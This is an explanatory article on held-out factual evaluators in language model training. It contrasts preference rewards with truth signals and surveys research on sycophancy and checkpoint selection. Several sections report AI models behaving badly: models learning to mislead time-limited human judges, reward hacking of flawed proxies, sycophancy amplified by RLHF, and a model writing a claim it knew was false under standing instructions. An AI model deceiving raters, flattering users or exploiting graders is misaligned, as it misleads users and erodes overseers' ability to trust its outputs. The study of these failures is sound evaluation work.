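# Held-out factual evaluators in language model training and release

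## What a held-out factual evaluator is

A held-out factual evaluator tests how often a language model's statements are true. It consists of questions, reference answers and a grader, none of which the developer uses to train that model. The grader marks the model's answers correct or incorrect, and can be a person, a short program or a second language model.

Developers need such a test mostly because they keep changing models that people already use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, focused on personality and helpfulness. Developers often judge such updates by preference signals, which are measures of approval such as thumbs-up clicks or side-by-side choices between two answers. A held-out factual evaluator supplies a truth signal, which measures whether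 an output is correct, regardless of whether anyone likes it.

### How developers update a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer fits the model to a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but does not yet behave as an assistant. Most updates change the later stages, called post-training.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. As the overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the developer collects prompts with examples of good responses and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable. In the notation of *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of post-training for reasoning, π(y | x) is the probability that the model π gives response y to prompt x, and fine-tuning maximises the sum of log π(y | x) over all the example pairs. That sum has no term for truth, so if an example contains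 a false date, fine-tuning makes the false date more probable too.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function R(x, y) scores each one, and training maximises the expected score. Where a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic, the reward can be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Open-ended conversation can't be checked this way, so developers commonly derive the reward from people's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then trains against the reward model's score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model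 directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Large developers combine several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer. It notes that how it weights these rewards shapes the resulting model. An update can therefore be as small as adding one reward or changing one weight. In production, developers repeat this loop, each time with new preference data and reward models.

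A training run produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and the developer has to pick one. The latest is often not the best. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of picking among checkpoints of small models. In each of three comparisons, picking the last checkpoint gave the best result in only two or three of 12 cases. Picking by the reward on validation prompts was also unreliable, since in one comparison it gave the best result in none of the 12 cases.

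The developer then tests the chosen checkpoint before release. OpenAI's tests include automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests and a small A/B test, in which a few users get the new model and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Published results can come from any point in this process, so it is worth checking which checkpoint a document reports on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that its figures come from the final checkpoints unless it notes otherwise.

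### Three uses of one measurement

Suppose a developer has 1,000 factual questions and an answer key. It can use them at three points in this process, with quite different consequences.

A developer can use the evaluator's score as a training reward, so that each correct answer makes similar answers more probable. It can also leave the questions out of training but run every candidate checkpoint on them and keep the one with the highest score. Or it can choose the checkpoint on other grounds and run the questions only once, as a final test. A final test is a release gate if a bad result can stop the release. Many final tests are not release gates. OpenAI, for example, wrote in May 2025 that it had used its tests of hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to block a launch.

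Developers do not use a held-out evaluator's score as a training reward. If they did, a high score could mean that the model has become more accurate, learned the answers to the evaluator's particular questions, or picked up whatever style the grader favours, and developers could not tell which from the score. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, an essay about tests of whether a model has the aims its developers intended, makes the general point that what developers leave out of training determines what they can measure afterwards.

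Choosing between checkpoints is a milder case. The questions never alter the model directly, so the evaluator remains held out, but the winning score tends to overstate the model's accuracy. If twenty checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 68%, and their scores on 1,000 questions varied independently, luck alone would put the best score at nearly 71%. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, the essay that the one above replies to, argues that rejecting finished models with a test is fundamentally different from training on it, but acknowledges that developers can still overfit to a test they use to choose between models.

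A cautious team keeps two sets of questions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) divide their benchmarks this way in *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a family of fully open Swiss models. They use development benchmarks to guide their iteration and never consult a further six when selecting checkpoints, so only those six can serve as a clean final test.

### What a developer can hold out

In a held-out test, a developer can keep four things separate from training: the questions, the reference answers or evidence behind them, the grader, and the people who see the results. Any one of these separations can fail while the others hold.

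*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, is a careful example of how to hold out questions. It has a public validation split, an unpublished test split, and a reserve of the remaining 672 items to replace the test split if it leaks. The two splits were drawn to be alike, so a new model that does far better on the public questions than on the secret ones has probably trained on the public ones. As evidence of this risk, *NitiBench+* cites GSM1k, a private rebuild of a public arithmetic benchmark, on which several model families scored up to 13 percent lower than on the original.

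Reference answers and evidence need different treatment because a factual test often has to draw on facts that the model has had a chance to learn. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a recall test of 2,104 questions, half of them private, and requires that Wikipedia support every answer. It uses Wikipedia because developers almost certainly train on it. The evidence is therefore public, but the answer key, which pairs each question with its accepted answer, needs protection.

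Developers most easily overlook the need to hold out the grader. *Select and Improve* evaluates its models on fresh prompts but scores them with the same function it used as the training reward. Reusing the grader does little harm when it checks a number. It matters much more when the grader is a language model, because a model that has learned to exploit the grader's faults on training questions will also exploit them on new ones. Scale Labs' *MASK* page, a public ranking of models by honesty, uses 500 private examples but names the two OpenAI models that interpret the answers, GPT-4o and o3-mini, so anyone could train against those graders without seeing the private examples.

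A team that sees the score after every update will use it to guide the next one, even if no test question ever enters the training data. Cheng and colleagues try to prevent this by having Kaggle, a data-science platform, run every evaluation, although Kaggle belongs to Google, whose Gemini models are on the leaderboard. As an example of what happens without such limits, *NitiBench+* cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, which found that providers tested dozens of private variants and published the best.

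A held-out factual evaluator, in the strict sense, is one whose questions, answer key and grader are not used in training. Limiting who sees the results adds further protection, which matters more as the developer runs the test more times.

### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

A statement is accurate if it is true. It is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, so a statement can be honest without being accurate, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence.

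*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), the study behind the Scale Labs ranking, defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues ask about a fact several times in neutral terms, then ask again in a setting that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement for a client with something to hide. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral answer, they count it as a lie. They measure accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the truth.

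Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Developers are therefore mistaken when they report better factual scores as evidence that a model is more honest, a confusion that Ren and colleagues found to be common.

Calibration can also change on its own. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities matched its success rate closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. A related measure is the abstention rate, which is how often a model answers that it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of difficult questions correctly, and Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly. But when GPT-5 did not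 answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer, while Claude 4.1 Opus had one of the lowest such rates in the study.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card shows that a new model can improve on some factual measures and worsen on others. On the public questions of AA-Omniscience, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, so the difference between the two counts barely changed. On the public part of MASK, its honesty fell. For instance, when standing instructions steered it toward writing that the moon landing was faked, it would do so even though it had identified the claim as false in its written reasoning.

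The evaluator measures accuracy first. Measuring calibration requires it, because a model's confidence can be compared with its success only after its answers are marked right or wrong. Measuring honesty requires additional neutral and pressured prompts, and even a perfectly honest model misinforms its users if its beliefs are false. The evaluator should record abstentions separately from the start, since "I don't know" and a confident error both fail to count as correct but cause different harm.

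### A running example

In the last training stage of the smaller Apertus model, its score on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges response quality, rose from 32.7 to 42.7. Its average over the six held-out benchmarks fell from 52.6 to 51.7. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because most of the fall came from one set of science questions, the six benchmarks test reasoning as well as knowledge, and the previous stage had raised both figures. Still, the average over the 37 development benchmarks rose slightly, from 54.8 to 55.0, so Xu and colleagues would have had no overall sign of a loss without the held-out set.

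In a simpler, hypothetical case, a developer has trained a new checkpoint to replace its current model. Users shown answers from both side by side prefer the new checkpoint's 56% of the time. On the same 1,000 held-out factual questions, the current model answers 680 correctly and the new checkpoint answers 640.

| | Old model | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Share of user comparisons won | 44% | 56% |
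| Held-out questions correct, of 1,000 | 680 | 640 |

The preference signal supports release, but the truth signal counts against it. The developer has to find out whether the new checkpoint is really less accurate, since a gap of 40 answers might be partly due to chance, the selection of questions or the grader. If the loss is real, the developer must then decide whether users preferring the new checkpoint's answers is any reason to release it.

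## Why approval from users and raters does not show accuracy

In the running example, users prefer the new checkpoint although it answers fewer factual questions correctly. Both results can be right, because people who choose between two answers often don't know which one is true. They judge by what they can see, such as whether an answer agrees with them, sounds confident or cites sources. Developers also train models on these choices, so if raters regularly prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, training rewards the model for producing it.

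### How comparisons become a reward

A rater reads a prompt x and two answers, A and B, and picks one. To turn many such picks into a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r(x, y), and the probability that raters prefer A depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

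Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Solving the formula for the difference gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)), which is called the log-odds. If 80% of raters prefer A, d is about 1.39. If only 40% do, d is about −0.41, so B has the higher reward.

The developer adjusts the reward model until these predicted probabilities match the raters' picks as closely as possible. In the ideal case, training the language model on that reward, with the usual penalty for drifting, has a simple result:

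new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β r(x, y))

Here β measures how strongly training shifts probability towards high-reward answers, and β = 0 means no change. Direct preference optimization uses the same comparisons, so raters' mistakes affect it too.

Neither formula contains a term for truth, so the reward tracks accuracy only as far as the raters' choices do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, calls the difference between the true objective and the proxy reward the proxy gap. For example, a flawed proxy might give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

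### How rater errors enter the reward

Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with an inaccurate one. On 70% of prompts, they have no stake in the answer and pick the accurate one 80% of the time. On the other 30%, the accurate answer contradicts their own view, and they pick it only 40% of the time. Overall, they pick the accurate answer in 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% of comparisons. A developer who checked the raters' choices against an answer key might see that figure and conclude that the data favour accuracy.

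That conclusion would hold if the raters' mistakes were random, but they follow a pattern. On ordinary prompts the accurate answer has a reward advantage of 1.39, while on the contested prompts the inaccurate answer has an advantage of 0.41. A reward model will learn both differences if it can recognise the contested prompts, for instance because the user states the view or because the view is a common misconception. If the raters were instead right 68% of the time on every prompt, the accurate answer would have an advantage of 0.75 everywhere, and their errors would only weaken the signal.

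The consequences depend on how hard the developer trains. Suppose the model has two possible answers to each prompt and initially gives the accurate one 70% of the time. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of an accurate answer by 4 on ordinary prompts and by 2/3 on contested ones.

| β | Accurate on ordinary prompts | Accurate on contested prompts | Accurate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
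| 1 | 90% | 61% | 81% |
| 2 | 97% | 51% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 24% | 77% |
| 10 | 100% | 4% | 71% |

At β = 2, the model has become 13 points more accurate on average but 19 points less accurate on the contested prompts. A factual test would show a clear improvement if it reported only the average or included no contested prompts. Further training erodes the average gain as well.

The reward can favor confidence in the same way. If raters who can't check an answer tend to pick the one that sounds surer, a confident wrong answer gets a higher reward than a hesitant correct one. Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone and good formatting among the traits that regularly win approval and that training then exploits. The comparisons don't show which picks were mistaken, and a later section gives a proof that a training record can't reveal its own errors.

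### When training increases sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences increases it. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and sort the model's possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. If p is the probability that the model agrees before training, then for light training (a small β) their result is:

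change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of correcting responses)

Sycophancy on a prompt therefore rises if agreeing responses receive more reward on average than correcting ones. In the worked example, p starts at 0.3 on the contested prompts, so the formula gives a rise of 8.5 points at β = 1, close to the exact figure of 9.1. A model that almost never agrees with a false belief will hardly change, because p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has few agreeing responses to reinforce.

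Training increases sycophancy when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones, where r is the reward and β increases with the strength of training. When β is large, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can dominate their group's average. Sycophancy can then rise even if correcting responses earn more reward on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward difference to the raters. They take every pairing of an agreeing response with a correcting one, convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response to log-odds, and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average exactly when this average is positive. Agreeing responses can win most pairings and still receive lower rewards on average. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response in nine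 pairings out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the agreeing response is absurd. The nine wins contribute about 0.41 each and the loss −4.60, so the average is slightly negative, and light training reduces sycophancy.

One study measured how often real rewards favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief. For each prompt, it compared 64 responses that endorsed the belief with 64 that corrected it, scoring them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses earned a higher average reward. The study then tested whether this difference predicts behaviour by sampling N responses from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

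So these reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, even though every prompt pushed towards error. Training a model with them would make it more truthful in some conversations and more sycophantic in others, as in the worked example. The 30–40% figure is only a rough guide to production systems, because Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting responses and did not use large developers' private reward models.

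Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with a false belief in the prompt. Raters may find agreement more supportive, even if they don't share the belief, or they may hold the belief themselves and pick the answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but they did not test this. The conjecture would apply to user feedback such as the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI turned into a reward for GPT-4o, since those clicks come from the people who asked the questions.

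They also derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from rising: subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. In the worked example, the penalty would be 0.41 on the contested prompts, just enough to cancel the advantage of agreeing responses. But the penalty applies only where the user's belief is false, so correcting the biased preference signal requires the developer to know which beliefs are false. Even with the penalty, the model would be only as accurate on those prompts as it was before training.

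### Traits that win approval

People also reward traits other than agreement. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from models that can search the web. To learn which features of an answer win votes, the study added them to the Bradley-Terry model and estimated a coefficient for each. Longer answers and answers with more citations did better.

For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. On their normalised scale, one extra unit of either kind would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

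These are correlations, and a claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true. But they suggest that voters favor answers with citations without opening them. A developer who trained on these votes would reward models for adding links, whether or not the links supported the claims.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They tested the models on 1,024 new source texts per task and used GPT-4o to check the output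 for false or harmful content.

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After training with comments, its posts beat those of the original model about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% (from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49). One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. El and Zou report the rise in disinformation as 188.6%, which is correct but makes it easy to miss that such posts remained rare.

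Harmful content usually increased across both models, both training methods and all the measures, though often by less than one percentage point. But competing for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful. Llama's social media posts also became more popular, yet their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

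Most of the evidence comes from simulated audiences. In a check with real people, participants chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so at least some of the persuasive gain carried over to real readers. The simulated audience had no product description or article to check the messages against. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts, which might reduce the effect.

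Training a model to write in a manner people like can also make it less accurate, even without any votes or rewards. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used GPT-4o to make 3,667 model responses from real conversations warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and compared each with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

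The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, from original error rates of between 4% and 35%. It grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. (The range of 10 to 30 points in the abstract is higher than the average for plain questions.)

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations:

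- **General damage from fine-tuning.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic problems. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- **Shorter answers.** Warm responses were shorter, but after adjusting for length the increase in errors was still 7.0 points.
- **Any change of style.** Models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better. Ibrahim and colleagues had run this control on two models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the first version of the study, and added GPT-4o in the final one.

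A factual evaluator that used only standard multiple-choice questions, such as those in MMLU, would have shown almost no change in four of these five models. The models lost accuracy when they answered in their own words, and they lost more when the user had revealed a feeling or a mistaken belief.

The experiment does not show that warmth must reduce accuracy. The models learned from one set of rewritten conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues say that other ways of training for warmth may have different effects. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, try something similar for safety. They found that warmth training makes models easier to trick into harmful output, and asked whether warmth itself or the training data caused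 this. Their alternative data pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, so the examples contain warmth without agreement. Because they studied safety, it is an open question whether such data would also preserve factual accuracy.

### Whether training teaches models to mislead raters

Rewarding approval could also teach models to make their mistakes harder to notice, which would be worse than agreeable errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happens under a standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their study became a well-known example of the danger, but other researchers have since disputed it.

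Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is whether the answer is correct, the human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward. They hypothesized that a model trained on the training reward would get better at winning human approval without getting better at the task.

They tested it on two tasks. In the first, a model based on Llama-2-7B answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs. The training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot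 study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged the outputs the models produced before and after training, using 250 questions per task. For the first task, 35 experienced readers could refer to the story and had three minutes per question. For the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

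| | Questions, reward fitted to judged arguments | Questions, reward fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so nearly all the extra approval went to answers that were no better. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, judges became much more likely to accept the wrong answer. When the reward was fitted to judged arguments, for instance, they accepted 65.1% of these wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before. The trained models cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests the judges thought of.

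The dispute is over the claim that the training was standard. Researchers who had planned to build on the study re-ran its code and noticed that the trained question-answering model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut every story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model. In most cases the remaining text did not contain the answer, so the model could do little better than guess. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The paper mentioned neither limitation.

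The critics then repaired one of the three settings, which used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. True accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original set-up, it had stayed near 50%, the same as guessing between two answers.

When the critics reintroduced the missing-text problem in their new set-up, accuracy dropped a lot, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference between the original and new results. The critics did not repeat the tests with human judges or repair the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but said they would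 be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

In reply, the researchers defended both choices as realistic. They said cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and developers with less computing power than the largest companies may still have to do it. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but granted that intention is a matter of degree.

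That defence means the experiment shows only what can happen when the reward cannot distinguish a true answer from a persuasive one and the model often lacks the information to answer truthfully. Some real training will meet that condition, but the study can't show how much, and its numbers should not be used as estimates for standard training.

The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that products have already misled users as a result. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from the feedback of paid annotators in a standard pipeline. Annotators can have instructions, time and source documents, and usually judge answers to someone else's question, whereas users often ask because they don't know the answer, and may have feelings about it. Results from one group are therefore weak evidence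 about the other, and a developer who adds a reward from user clicks should not assume that earlier results with annotators still apply.

### When approval tracks accuracy

The repaired experiment suggests that a developer can expect approval to follow accuracy when the rater can check the evidence. The reward model in that experiment had the story, and its instructions identified which quotations matched the text exactly. An argument built on an invented quotation could no longer pass as well supported, so the easiest way to get a higher reward was to be right more often.

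Raters who have the evidence may not have time to use it. The human judges in Wen and colleagues' study were given the full text of the story, but had only three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour. Their judgements of programs show the same limit. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with the training reward (0.59), which checked only two simple tests, than with true correctness (0.49).

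Short factual questions are easier to check, and there are some signs that people judge them better. In Search Arena, longer answers had less than half the advantage on factual questions that they had on prompts in general. In a separate comparison, users who asked factual questions preferred a model with web search to the same model without it, even though Miroyan and colleagues had hidden the search model's citations. These users may have preferred accuracy, or they may have just liked the more precise figures and names, since nobody checked whether the winning answers were true. Factual questions made up only 19% of the prompts.

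Other mistakes persist even when raters could check the answer. A rater who likes answers that support the user, or who is sure of a false belief, may never look at the evidence, so giving them more time does little. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, having someone other than the user judge the answer might help. It would not help with misconceptions that most people share, because the second rater would probably share them too.

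A developer can trust approval more when raters have the relevant evidence, enough time to read it and no stake in the answer. These conditions can hold for arithmetic, short programs with thorough tests, or questions about a document the rater has read. They are much less likely to hold for medical advice, long research reports or a conversation in which a distressed user asks for agreement. Even in the easier cases, the developer needs some answers whose correctness is already known to confirm that raters are choosing the accurate ones.

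### Accuracy as a fixed requirement

Even if approval is an unreliable guide to accuracy, a developer could still train on both and give accuracy a large weight. Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a stricter approach in *Position*, which argues that developers should align AI to people's aspirations and not their flaws. In their approach, the model maximises competence, meaning how well it solves the user's actual problem, but must stay within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

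If a developer adds up weighted scores for preference and accuracy, a large enough lead in user preference can make up for any number of wrong answers. A fixed accuracy requirement prevents this. In the running example, if the minimum were 68%, the current model's score, a new checkpoint whose true accuracy was 64% would fail even if every user preferred it.

Kazeev and Phan argue that accuracy must be measured separately from preferences, because people say they want accurate answers but reward the ones that feel right to them. They cite surveys in which people in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated. A model trained on these people's approval would tend to repeat the mistake. They think it helps somewhat to ask raters what they would prefer if their belief turned out to be false, but that this still makes accuracy depend on preference. They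 would instead measure accuracy with calibration tests and by scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known.

This is an argument about what developers should do, but Kazeev and Phan do not say how high the minimum should be. They concede that a developer can't enforce the limits with full strictness, because users would abandon an assistant that lectured them for requesting a sales pitch. As a compromise, they would let the model write a persuasive pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

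The choice of measures also needs some care. A model that knows very little can still be well calibrated if it gives every answer low confidence, so calibration can't replace a count of correct answers. A model can also satisfy every limit in the scheme by declining to answer, but this makes it less competent. If the accuracy requirement were only a maximum rate of false statements, a model could meet it by abstaining on every hard question, so the requirement has to specify both how many questions the model must answer correctly and how many it may get wrong.

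## Building a factual evaluator

If a release requirement sets both a minimum number of correct answers and a maximum number of wrong ones, the developer needs a test that counts the two separately. To build one, the developer chooses the domains, writes questions, fixes the reference answers, picks a grader, sets a scoring rule and checks the grader against people. These steps are simplest for short questions with one right answer. Such questions miss many of the errors that models make in long answers, in conversations and about recent events, so other designs cover those cases.

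### Choosing the domains

A test can only reveal a loss of accuracy in the subjects it covers. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering, where people increasingly use language models and need precise facts. Together these domains account for 44% of US wages. Cheng and colleagues instead collected questions that many people had shown interest in. Their approach suits a developer checking an update, because the test resembles what users will ask the new version.

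The mix of questions can become lopsided if it isn't planned. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), became a standard test of factual recall. But *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that 119 of its questions were about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and that a third of the questions asked for a date. On such a test, a checkpoint that had become worse only at dates would look less accurate in general.

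A developer whose users write in several languages also needs to test in more than English. According to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian news report on a study by University College London and UNESCO, the same model's answers to nearly half of the climate questions differed between languages.

### Writing the questions

A good short question has a single answer that is supported by evidence and does not change over time. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, lists these among SimpleQA's criteria. Vague wording can easily leave a question with more than one answer. Jackson and colleagues use software to draft questions from authoritative sources and then revise them. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the revised version asks for a Privy Council case from 2020. The software also drops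 questions about the source rather than the subject, such as when Python's documentation was last changed.

Makers of public benchmarks usually favour hard questions, so that the best models have room to improve. When several SimpleQA questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on their set than on the original, and two newer Claude models scored about 4 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not used in the selection, scored 2.9 points higher. The filter probably explains some of these changes, since a model does worse on questions chosen because it answered them wrongly.

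The same effect could mislead a developer comparing two versions of a model. Keeping only questions the current model gets wrong would give it a score of zero and make any replacement look better, while keeping only questions it gets right would make any replacement look worse. Filtering with unrelated models avoids both problems. The developer should also keep some easy questions, because an update can make a model fail questions it used to answer correctly.

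Some tests measure abstention by asking about things that don't exist. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared questions about invented artworks and research papers with questions about real but obscure ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. A test that used only invented items would therefore overstate how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

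### Fixing the reference answers

Every SimpleQA question came with at least two web sources, found by different people, but the sources did not always agree. Haas and colleagues first removed near-duplicates, questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and surplus questions on overrepresented topics, which left 1,218 questions. They compared the reference answers with the cited sources and with the answers of models that could search the web, then removed another 145 questions (12%) as ambiguous or conflicting. Finally, they filtered the questions by difficulty, which reduced the set to 1,000.

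The 12% figure is surprisingly high, given that SimpleQA's estimated error rate was about 3%. It is higher partly because Haas and colleagues removed ambiguous questions as well as wrong ones, but their preference for hard questions may also have contributed. A question with a wrong answer key looks hard because accurate models are marked wrong on it, so selecting hard questions also selects faulty ones. It is therefore safer to check the answer key after selecting for difficulty.

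Numerical answers need a stated tolerance. Haas and colleagues require an exact match for counts up to 50, but generally allow about 1% either way for numbers up to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones. If the answer is 8,282, for instance, they accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The loss in the running example is 4 points, so changing the tolerances between the two tests could hide much of that loss or exaggerate it.

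### Choosing a grader

Models rarely reply with just a name or a number, so most benchmarks use a language model as the grader. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response. In AA-Omniscience, it assigns one of four grades. If the reference answer is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model says it doesn't know, the question counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues tried four graders, including GPT-5, and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed best with manual grading.

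Hedged answers cause many of the difficulties in grading. To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's grader mark each response ten times at a setting that made its output more random, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Under their revised instructions, a response that lists several possible answers without settling on one counts as not attempted, so a model can't gain marks by listing guesses.

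Changing the grader can also change the scores. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind AA-Omniscience, names GPT-5.6 Luna as the benchmark's current grader in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A developer who changes graders should regrade the current model's stored answers along with the new checkpoint's answers.

### Scoring errors and abstentions

If a test counts only correct answers, a guess can never lower the score, so a model does best by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that makes guessing costly. They pick a confidence threshold t, tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and award:

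- 1 point for a correct answer
- 0 points for an abstention
- −t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

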